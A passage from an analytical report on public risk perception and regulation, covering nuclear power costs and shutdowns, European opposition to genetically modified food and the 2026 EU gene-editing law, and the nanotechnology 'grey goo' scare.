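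*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) comes closest to separating regulation from the other causes of rising costs. It breaks down the cost of American plants by component and identifies which changes in materials, prices and labour raised the cost of each. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, which are expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The containment building, the thick shell that keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

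Regulation raised costs substantially, but much of the increase would probably have happened anyway. It may not be possible to say more exactly how much regulation added. If workers stand idle while supervisors wait for an inspector to approve a redesigned pipe, the accounts record the delay as low productivity, although a rule caused it. At another plant, the same entry might appear because a contractor ordered the wrong pipe.

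### What the shutdowns in Germany and Japan cost

The costs of closing existing reactors are easier to estimate, because the expensive part has already been built and researchers can observe what replaces the electricity. Germany had been planning to phase out nuclear power since around 2000, but its government postponed the closures months before the Fukushima accident. After the accident, the government reversed the postponement and shut almost half of the country's reactors within months. The last three closed in 2023.

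Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha studied the closures up to 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records of power plant operations and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each remaining plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity had filled most of the gap. They then estimated how much extra air pollution people breathed and how many deaths it caused. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from around 1,100 additional deaths annually. The 2022 published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They found that the benefits of avoiding accidents and waste were far smaller than this cost, unless one greatly overestimates the risk of an accident.

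The deaths in this estimate are statistical, so nobody can identify the victims, and the total depends on assumptions about how deadly fine particles are at European concentrations. The money figure also depends on the value economists assign to a life. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, since coal smoke kills people every day and no German reactor had ever had a serious accident. Germany could have saved lives by closing its coal plants before its reactors.

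After Fukushima, Japan shut down all of its reactors and replaced them with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi asked whether people had died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes. They compared regions, since prices rose much more in those that had relied heavily on nuclear power. They estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use, and then how much the lower use increased deaths in very cold weather.

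By one estimate, higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident caused about 1,280 additional deaths during cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, a worker who developed lung cancer. The evacuation killed far more people, many of them elderly patients. The cold-weather estimate is less certain than the German one because it depends on two successive statistical relationships and because Japan was also urging people to save electricity at the time. But it suggests that the reaction to the accident did considerably more harm than the radiation.

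A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the regulators and the plant's owner, which had failed to prepare for a large tsunami. Stricter regulators might have prevented both the accident and the shutdown. The 1,280 deaths therefore resulted partly from weak regulation before 2011, as well as from overreaction afterwards.

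### What strict oversight may have bought

This complication is part of a broader defence of nuclear regulation. The rules may be part of the reason American commercial reactors have an excellent safety record, though critics cite that record as evidence that the rules were excessive. *Nuclear reactions*, an article on public attitudes after Three Mile Island, describes public distrust as a counterweight to the industry's pressure for looser regulation. Without that distrust, American regulators might have become as close to the industry as Japanese regulators did.

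It is difficult to test how much each rule improved safety, because serious accidents are so rare that a country can run reactors with lax safety standards for decades without one. The argument that the rules improved safety is much stronger for backup cooling systems and trained operators than for the closure of German reactors that already had both. A rule can also improve safety but cost far more than the improvement is worth, particularly if it keeps a coal plant running.

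Several of the public's other concerns still look justified. In 1975 and 1976, about 65 percent of Americans called the disposal of radioactive waste a "major problem", more than said so about any danger from reactor operation. Half a century later, the United States still stores its spent fuel at the plants. The amount of waste is small and the storage has a good safety record, so this is more a political failure than a public health disaster, but the industry had promised a solution. The worry about weapons was also reasonable. OTA notes that all known reactors could help a country produce nuclear weapons in some way, and India had used plutonium from a research reactor in its 1974 test. The minority who said in the 1970s that nuclear power was too expensive predicted its cost better than the 39 percent who volunteered "cheap" as one of its main advantages.

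### Licensing reform up to 2026

American nuclear policy is now becoming less restrictive. Montana and Wisconsin, two of the states that restricted reactors around 1980, have repealed their restrictions. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. It cut licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and directed the NRC to regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy.

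President Trump went much further in an executive order in May 2025. He criticised the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the downsides, and called for decisions on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's rules, to be final by November 2026, and asked the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very low doses. Critics say the model is too pessimistic at such doses and blame it for expensive precautions with little benefit. Its defenders reply that the effects at these doses are too small to measure reliably, and that proportionality is the most reasonable assumption for now.

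An earlier reform gives some reason to expect only modest gains from faster approval. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence to build and run a reactor, so utilities no longer had to apply separately for permission to run one after building it. The first reactors completed under that system, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were licensed in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. The project cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came after licensing, from problems with design, suppliers and construction. Faster approval will save money and time, but it won't make up for a workforce that has almost no experience of building reactors.

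Reformers also have to consider how the public would react to another accident. Rankin et al. reviewed more than 200 surveys and concluded that an accident can quickly damage the support that strict regulation and years without accidents slowly build. Support is high in 2026, but a majority still oppose a reactor in their own area. A serious accident at a plant that had gone through a shortened review would probably harm the industry far more than a few extra months of review would have.

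## Why did genetically modified food alarm Europe, and what rules followed?

Much of Europe turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, even though it has never had an accident on the scale of the big reactor accidents, which gave people something concrete to fear. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new varieties for more than five years.

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from organisms whose genetic material people have deliberately altered in a laboratory. In *An overview of attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Scott, Inbar and colleagues define it slightly more broadly to include changes to RNA and proteins. Most GM crops on the market contain a gene inserted from another species. Some survive a weedkiller that would otherwise damage them, and others produce their own insecticide.

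Most scientists think GM food is as safe to eat as any other food. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) quotes a 2012 statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that every respected organisation to examine the evidence had reached this conclusion. The paper also cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 88 percent of the association's members, but only 37 percent of American adults, called GM food safe. The 51-point gap was the largest on any issue in the survey, which also covered evolution and climate change. The consensus is mainly about whether the food is safe to eat, but GM crops raise other concerns. For example, weedkiller-tolerant crops have encouraged resistant weeds, and many people dislike seed patents for reasons unrelated to safety.

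### What the polls found

The European Commission surveyed Europeans about biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010 in its Eurobarometer polls. Optimism about biotechnology in general fell during the 1990s to a low in 1999 and then recovered, but GM food stayed unpopular. In 2010, 23 percent of respondents agreed that developing GM food should be encouraged and 61 percent disagreed.

Europe's alarm about GM food did not extend to all genetic engineering. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, describe group discussions in ten countries in which people were generally positive about medical uses but much less impressed by GM food. They asked why anyone needed it when the shops were already full. When pollsters also put the 1999 Eurobarometer questions to Americans, 69 percent agreed that GM food was useful, compared with 46 percent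 of Europeans.

American opinion has since become less favourable. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 51 percent in 2019. Women were more likely than men to think so in 2019, by 58 percent to 42 percent.

Pew Research Center's *Publics express a mix of views* (2020) reports that across 20 places worldwide, a median of 48 percent of people called GM food unsafe to eat, 13 percent called it safe, and 37 percent said they did not know enough to judge. Russians were the most negative (70 percent unsafe, 9 percent safe), while Australians were evenly split at 31 percent each. About half of respondents in Japan and the Netherlands had no opinion, and uncertainty tended to be higher where governments restrict GM food more.

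Gallup interviewed 150,000 people in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll. According to ISAAA's *Higher Income Nations See Harm in GM Food* (2020), 48 percent expected GM food mostly to harm people over the next 20 years, and in Greece 84 percent did. People in lower-income countries were more hopeful, with 42 percent expecting it mostly to help. ISAAA promotes biotechnology in developing countries, so it had an interest in stressing that contrast, but the pattern makes sense because higher yields matter more to people who farm or spend half their income on food.

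### Mad cow disease and the first soya shipments

Europe changed its mind when it did in large part because of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. This fatal brain disease spread through British herds in the 1980s because cattle ate feed that contained the remains of other animals. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996, the government admitted that BSE had probably infected people, who were dying of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

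The first American shipments of GM soya reached Europe that autumn. Exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya, and manufacturers used it in a wide range of processed foods without labelling it. Regulators told the public that it was safe, but many Europeans had just seen similar assurances about BSE prove wrong. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it was a signal event, which people took as a warning about food regulation in general. The psychologist Lynn Frewer describes both BSE and GM food as objects of "public fear and cynicism" about how authorities manage food risks.

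Campaigners and newspapers then amplified the concern. Greenpeace tried to block soya ships, and British tabloids wrote about "Frankenstein food". In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. The Royal Society later judged the work badly flawed, but the story ran for months. The frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the large supermarkets followed in 1999. They could do this easily because ordinary soya was available and no shopper would miss the GM kind. Removing the ingredients also meant that Europeans never had the chance to get used to GM products the way Americans did, without much noticing.

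Early sales of two GM tomato products suggest that the public reaction could have been different. Calgene's Flavr Savr, the first commercial GM food, went on sale in the United States in May 1994 and had a longer shelf life than ordinary tomatoes. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, says that Calgene labelled the tomatoes, supplied brochures about the genetic engineering and printed a telephone number for questions, and that demand held up despite protests. In Britain, two supermarket chains sold a labelled GM tomato purée from February 1996. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well for about three years, including during the worst of the BSE scandal. Shoppers seem to have minded GM food less when they knew what they were buying and how they benefited from it.

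BSE only partly explains the alarm, because some countries turned against GM food without having had the disease. In 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming, though Austria did not confirm its first BSE case until 2001. The BSE scandal probably did most to turn British opinion against GM food and to weaken trust in food regulators generally. Other countries had their own reasons, including strong organic farming movements.

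### Perceived risk

The simplest explanation for the opposition is that people overestimated the danger, and some evidence supports it. DNA technology was already high on both axes of Slovic's 1987 map, well before GM food was controversial. In nearly every survey, people who see more risk in GM food are also more likely to oppose it.

But those early ratings came from the United States, where GM food went on sale without much trouble, so they cannot explain why Europeans in particular rebelled against it. GM food also did not stand out as especially dangerous when Pew Research Center asked about other products. Across the places surveyed, a median of 53 percent called produce grown with pesticides unsafe, and the same share said so of food with artificial preservatives. Both figures are higher than the one for GM food, yet European supermarkets sell plenty of these products.

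### Missing benefits

George Gaskell and colleagues explained the opposition differently, arguing that most opponents saw no reason to want GM food. They sorted respondents to the 1999 Eurobarometer by whether they thought GM food would "bring benefits to many people" and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

| Group | Share of respondents | Share who would encourage GM food |
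|---|---|---|
| Sees benefit, sees no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Sees benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| Sees neither | 6% | 27% |
| Sees risk, sees no benefit | 62% | 17% |

Believing that GM food was risky lowered support by 29 points among people who saw a benefit, but by only 10 among those who saw none. As the bottom two rows show, most people who saw no benefit did not want GM food even if they were not worried about it, so reassurance alone would probably not solve the problem.

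The researchers checked this with a regression of the form:

support = a + (b × benefit) + (c × risk) + (d × benefit × risk)

Because d was not zero, the same rise in perceived risk reduced support more for some people than for others. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of perceived risk reduced predicted support by about 0.7 points among people who strongly agreed that there were benefits, but by only about 0.3 among those who saw none. The result held after the researchers controlled for trust, knowledge, education, sex and general optimism about technology. They concluded that many people stop thinking about an innovation once they decide it is not an improvement, so information about its risks is more or less irrelevant to them. They contrasted this with mobile phones, which people bought because they were useful, even though the press often discussed whether they caused brain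 damage.

This is a good argument against relying on safety information alone, but the 62 percent excludes everyone who gave a neutral answer or didn't know, so it is not a share of all Europeans. The survey measured perceived risk by whether people agreed that GM food "poses no risk to future generations", and someone with only a slight doubt might well disagree. Perceived risk may also have had a weak effect among those who saw no benefit partly because their support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

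A bigger difficulty is that American shoppers gained no more from weedkiller-tolerant soya than Europeans did, since the main benefit went to farmers, yet far more Americans called GM food useful. The products alone therefore cannot explain why fewer Europeans saw a benefit. In Gaskell and colleagues' data, people who saw only a risk had less trust in government, industry and shops than those who saw both a benefit and a risk, and were less optimistic about technology in general. Some Europeans may have denied the benefits because they distrusted the companies that advertised them.

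### Moral opposition

Scott, Inbar and Rozin suspected that many opponents of genetically modified food rejected it as wrong in itself, whatever its risks and benefits. To measure this moral opposition, they surveyed 1,022 Americans in 2013, matched to the population on age, sex and income, and kept the responses of the 859 who passed two attention checks.

Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and then whether they agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers dropped 56 people who agreed with this statement but said they were not opposed. Of the 803 people who remained, 64 percent were opponents, and 71 percent of those opponents wanted a ban regardless of the consequences. These absolute opponents made up 46 percent of the sample.

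Absolute opponents also reacted with the most disgust. Participants read short descriptions of people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. The averages were 5.5 for absolute opponents, 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

The same team later put the question to national samples in three countries. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) breaks down each sample, and *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports the proportion of opponents whose opposition was absolute.

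| Country | Supporters | Absolute opponents | Other opponents | Absolute share of all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 53% | 12% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 73% | 10% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 85% | 6% | 93.1% |

The transatlantic difference on this measure is large, but absolute opponents are a majority even in the United States. They were also more willing than other opponents to take part in activism, and less willing to eat the food. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) reports something similar from a representative German study, in which opponents held more absolutist views than supporters and were willing to donate more to keep GM products out than supporters were to let them in. Their greater willingness to donate would help a campaign against GM food even if the two sides were equal in number.

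Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, objected that people who condemn GM food also believe it is harmful, and that this belief drives their opposition. They could not find a single anti-GM book, pamphlet or website that acknowledged any benefits of the technology. In their reanalysis of the American data, perceived risk predicted support for restrictions with a coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.09 for disgust. Among the absolute opponents, who said consequences did not matter, the coefficients were 0.56 and 0.08, so they were, if anything, more sensitive to perceived harm than the other opponents.

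In their view, the survey question asks people to imagine something they find unbelievable. Most people would agree that child prostitution should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits", but this doesn't mean they are indifferent to the harm it does to children.

That comparison is persuasive about the survey question, but it doesn't rule out moral opposition. People can refuse to weigh something's harms against its benefits precisely because they consider it so harmful. The important question for policy is whether new evidence of safety would change their minds. A correlation between perceived harm and support for restrictions can't answer it, because people who already object to something tend to believe the worst about it. Gray and Schein's headline claim that harm explains 24 to 30 times more of the variation than disgust is also too strong. They got it by squaring the coefficients,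 which gives a fair comparison only if perceived risk and disgust are unrelated.

Moral judgment also plays a large role in the European data. In an earlier analysis of the 1999 survey, Gaskell and colleagues found that moral acceptability and usefulness each predicted support for biotechnologies more strongly than risk did, with weights of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 compared with 0.2 to 0.35. Some people supported a technology they thought was risky, but there was no comparable group that supported GM food while thinking it immoral.

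Still, "absolute" probably overstates how fixed these views are. The same question classed 72 percent of Americans as absolute opponents of fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and it seems unlikely that most of them would hold to that at any cost. Inbar and colleagues reported in a 2019 talk that opposition to GM food responded to arguments that addressed the moral objection. Most Europeans also eat meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on imported GM soya, and few seem to regard this as a serious moral problem. The surveys are good evidence of a widespread feeling that GM food is wrong, but weaker evidence that half of all Americans would keep it illegal if it clearly saved lives.

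### Knowledge and confidence

Many people with firm views on GM food know little about genetics. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a survey in which only 57 percent of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and another in which 20 percent of Europeans thought that eating GM food could change their own genes. Ignorance does not explain the difference between Europe and the United States very well, though, because Americans did not know much either. In a survey that Scott and colleagues cite, Americans averaged about 61 percent on a true-or-false quiz about biotechnology, where guessing would give 50 percent.

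In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues compared what people knew about science and genetics with how well they thought they understood GM food. In representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, the more strongly people opposed GM food, the less they knew and the more they thought they understood. This pattern did not appear for climate change, so it is not true in general of people who disagree with scientists.

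Other studies partly agree. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* found that 21 percent of the participants with the highest confidence in their knowledge were extremely negative, compared with 10 to 14 percent of less confident people. *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods* (Hwang and Nam, 2020) found that consumers who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk and less benefit in GM food. But the British survey in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found equally high confidence among strong opponents and strong supporters of genetics, although the supporters did know more.

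People who know more science are more likely to accept GM food, but teaching opponents biology may not change their minds. In the Netherlands, Pew found that 50 percent of people with a higher education and at least three science courses called GM food safe, compared with 27 percent of equally educated people with fewer science courses. The courses may not have caused the difference, because people who like science choose to take more of them. A genetics quiz is also a poor test of whether someone is wrong to distrust seed companies or food regulators. And people who feel sure they already understand a subject are unlikely to sign up for lessons in it.

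### American and European rules

The United States decided in 1986 that it did not need a new law for genetic engineering. Under the White House's Coordinated Framework, three existing agencies divided the work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food safety, the Department of Agriculture assesses risks to other plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency covers crops that produce their own pesticide. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would judge foods from new plant varieties by their characteristics, regardless of how breeders had made them. Developers normally consult the agency before selling a GM food, but consultation is voluntary.

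This approach, called product-based regulation, let American farmers adopt GM crops quickly, but it had some failures. In 2000, a GM maize that regulators had allowed only in animal feed, because it might cause allergies, turned up in taco shells and led to a large recall. Most Americans also ate GM ingredients for more than two decades with no way to tell which foods contained them. Congress passed a national disclosure law only in 2016, after Vermont had required its own labels, and disclosure became mandatory in 2022.

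The EU regulates the process of genetic modification. Since 1990, European law has required special approval for any genetically modified organism (GMO), however harmless the change. Approvals stalled in October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. This de facto moratorium, which no law imposed, ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn.

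In the meantime the EU had rewritten its rules. A 2001 directive tightened the environmental assessment of GM crops, and two regulations of 2003 required a safety assessment and an authorisation for all GM food and animal feed. Companies must track GM ingredients through the supply chain and label any GM content. Accidental or technically unavoidable traces are exempt if they make up no more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label. A new scientific body, the European Food Safety Authority, assesses applications, but member states vote on them. The states usually fail to reach the required majority for or against, which leaves the Commission to decide.

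The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals, and that bans in six member states lacked the risk assessments that trade law requires. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval in advance. Since the moratorium had already ended, the ruling changed little. National bans continued, and in 2015 the EU let its members forbid the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use. More than half of them did so. European farmers, mostly in Spain, grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998.

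### The cost, and the case of Golden Rice

European shoppers have lost little that they would notice. The EU still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM, to feed its livestock. Farmers have probably lost more. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries. European farmers also have fewer of the pests that insect-resistant crops were designed for, so the gains they have missed are probably well below these averages.

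Europe's opposition to GM food may have done more serious harm in poorer countries. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize as food aid during a severe food shortage because some of it was GM. Its government gave health as a reason, but it also worried about losing exports to Europe.

The most famous case is Golden Rice, a GM rice that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills large numbers of young children in poor countries. The developers announced the rice in 2000 and intended to let poor farmers use it without a licence fee. Environmental groups opposed it from the start, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for farming, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in 2024.

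Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life years to the delay over the previous decade. The death of one small child accounts for dozens of life years. They also inferred from the government's inaction that, if Indian regulators were comparing costs with benefits, they must have believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman treated that sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

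The calculation assumes that India could have planted a working Golden Rice soon after 2000. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone say that no such rice existed. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much better one came only in 2005. When the International Rice Research Institute tested its leading variety in Philippine fields, it yielded less than the rice farmers already grew, so the breeders had to switch to another line. These critics argue that the crop was late mainly because it did not work well enough. They add that vitamin A capsules, fortified food and better diets were reducing the deficiency in the meantime.

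Supporters reply that the rules slowed the breeding, since every field trial needed a permit and the cost of approval forced developers to commit to one genetic line early. This seems right, but some of the delay was technical and would have happened under any rules, so 1.4 million life years is better read as an upper limit on the loss that opposition caused in India. The revoked Philippine permit is a clearer example of harm from opposition, because the rice had already passed its safety reviews and farmers were growing it.

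### The 2026 reform

Gene editing reopened the argument in Europe. Tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from these newer methods fall under the GMO law, so even a single deliberate change needed full GMO approval. Older methods, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause thousands of unknown mutations at random, remained exempt and involved few formalities.

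National governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and the Commission proposed a new law in 2023. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), and adopted the law on 17 June 2026. The law covers plants made with certain new genomic techniques (NGTs), either by editing the plant's own DNA or by inserting genes from plants it could naturally breed with.

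The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. A plant is NGT-1 if it has only a limited number of changes, all of a kind that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plant is exempt from most GMO rules. Seed bags need a label, but the food does not. All other plants made with these techniques are NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and full labelling. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide cannot be NGT-1, however small the change. Organic farmers may not use either category.

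The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules still cover these plants while the European Commission writes the detailed procedures. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route to market.

The European Commission's official reason for the reform is that the GMO law dates from 2001 and breeders can now make changes similar to those of conventional breeding. But science alone does not fully explain the result, because the rules for older GM crops have not changed even though the evidence that they are safe to eat has been strong for years. The campaign group GMWatch's *Review 606* (2026) notes that the industry has not managed to roll back those restrictions.

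Supporters of the EU law on new genomic techniques relied heavily on economic arguments. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the law as a way to make farmers more competitive and less dependent on imports. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes supporters who said that farmers had long called for these tools, and the farm lobby Copa-Cogeca called the vote a "landmark decision".

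There is little sign that the public demanded the change or had come to support genetic engineering. Supporters made up only 17 percent of the German sample and 9 percent of the French one. But GM food had become less salient, which probably gave politicians room to act. In a 2019 Eurobarometer on food safety, 27 percent of Europeans picked GM ingredients from a list of possible concerns, while 44 percent picked antibiotic, hormone and steroid residues in meat. The exceptions in the law also follow the old controversy closely. The law keeps strict rules for crops that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide, the traits that made GM crops notorious, and it protects organic farming, although neither exception depends on how precise the editing is.

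Opponents are now trying to overturn the law in court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (2026) reports that the Slovak government has sued in the Court of Justice, and that a German organic breeding association and others have gone to the EU's General Court. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farmers' association, wants Austria to support Slovakia and argues that the law violates the precautionary principle and consumers' freedom of choice. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which speaks for Austria's GM-free food sector, objects in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that most of the new products will reach shoppers without a label. This complaint has some force even if the food is safe. Unlabelled soya helped start the European revolt against GM food in 1996. If the law survives, European shops could be selling unlabelled gene-edited food from the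 summer of 2028.

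## Why did nanotechnology never become a widespread fear?

In 2003, many scientists and officials expected a public backlash against nanotechnology like the one against GM food. Large companies and governments backed the technology, it put ingredients shoppers could not see into everyday products, and it had its own doomsday scenario. But the backlash never came, and most people hardly noticed the technology.

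Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering set the upper limit at 100 nanometres in their report *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). Materials can behave differently at this scale, partly because of quantum effects and partly because small particles have much more surface for their mass. A sphere of diameter d has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/d, so a powder of 10-nanometre particles has a thousand times the surface of the same mass of 10,000-nanometre grains. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so the smaller particles may make a better catalyst, but they may also be more toxic.

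### Grey goo

The doomsday scenario came from the American engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described hypothetical machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In Drexler's example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of raw materials first. Drexler used the term "grey goo" for such machines if they escaped control and consumed the living world. The book covered the idea in only two paragraphs and a note, and in 2004 Drexler said publicly that he regretted coining the term.

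Other people made grey goo famous. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, warned of runaway machines in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton built his 2002 thriller *Prey* around them. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small campaign organisation that had previously concentrated on GM crops, published an 80-page report called *The Big Down*. The report called for a moratorium on research until there were safety protocols, according to Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*. Prince Charles, a well-known opponent of GM food, ordered several copies. At the end of April, news of his concerns put grey goo on the front pages.

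ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) notes that only four of the 80 pages discussed the kind of manufacturing that could lead to grey goo. It also reports that the industry feared a repeat of the GM dispute. The British government shared this fear, and its science minister, Lord Sainsbury, said the government was determined to stop nanotechnology from becoming a similar scare story. In June 2003 the government commissioned the two academies to study the subject.

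Scientists mostly dismissed grey goo. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that machines could not place individual atoms because atoms stick to whatever touches them. The academies found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. Prince Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario. *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (Times Higher Education, 2004) reports that by then the campaigners also called it a "red herring", although they still worried about "green goo", or out-of-control engineered organisms.

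That left the less dramatic question of whether tiny particles harm people who breathe or swallow them. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) complained that regulators had approved substances at ordinary particle sizes and did not test them again when manufacturers started using them at the nanoscale. This was a good point, since manufacturers made the particles smaller to get new properties. The two academies agreed that some nanoparticles would probably be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical. They also warned that carbon nanotubes (long, thin rolls of carbon) might act like asbestos fibres. But they thought most nanotechnologies posed no new health risks, because the particles are usually fixed inside a product.

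### What the polls found

The headlines did little to make nanotechnology familiar. In the survey the academies commissioned, 29 percent of Britons had heard of it and only 19 percent could give any definition. Among those who could, 68 percent expected it to improve life and 4 percent expected it to make life worse, but this small group was probably unusual.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* reports that in an American poll from August 2006, 10 percent said they had heard a lot about nanotechnology, 20 percent had heard some and 42 percent had heard nothing. A year later, the share who had heard nothing was still 42 percent. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Over half of Europeans have not heard of nanotechnology* (2010) reports that 55 percent of people in Europe had not heard of it in 2010, seven years after the grey goo headlines.

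People who had an opinion about nanotechnology tended to be positive. In *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies* (2009), Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys from Europe, North America and Japan. Three times as many people thought the benefits were greater than the risks as thought the opposite. However, 44 percent had no opinion. If everyone else took a side, about 42 percent saw mostly benefits and 14 percent mostly risks, so the undecided were the largest group. The researchers stressed how easily these opinions might change, according to Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech*.

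Steven Currall and colleagues compared nanotechnology with other technologies in a 2006 telephone survey of 503 Americans. Foresight Institute's *Public still sensible about nanotechnology* quotes Currall's summary that people thought nanotechnology riskier and less beneficial than solar power and vaccinations, but safer and more beneficial than pesticides, chemical disinfectants and alcoholic drinks. *Public Perception of Nanotechnology* (Farrelly 2006) quotes the journal's outline of the study, which says people also thought it safer and more beneficial than GM organisms. These results do not fit well with the idea that people fear whatever is new and unfamiliar, because nanotechnology was among the least familiar technologies on the list but ranked near the middle.

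These views were not firmly held, though. In the 2007 American poll, interviewers read out a short description of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks. Among people who had never heard of nanotechnology, the share who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits rose from 4 percent before the description to 31 percent after it. Many of them presumably had no opinion beforehand and were forming a first impression rather than changing their minds. The increase still suggests that a widely reported scare could have made people more fearful.

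### Scientists who worried more than the public

Experts were generally less worried than the public about nuclear power and GM food. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, found that nanotechnology was a partial exception. They put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and to 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post, choosing the scientists from the field's most cited authors.

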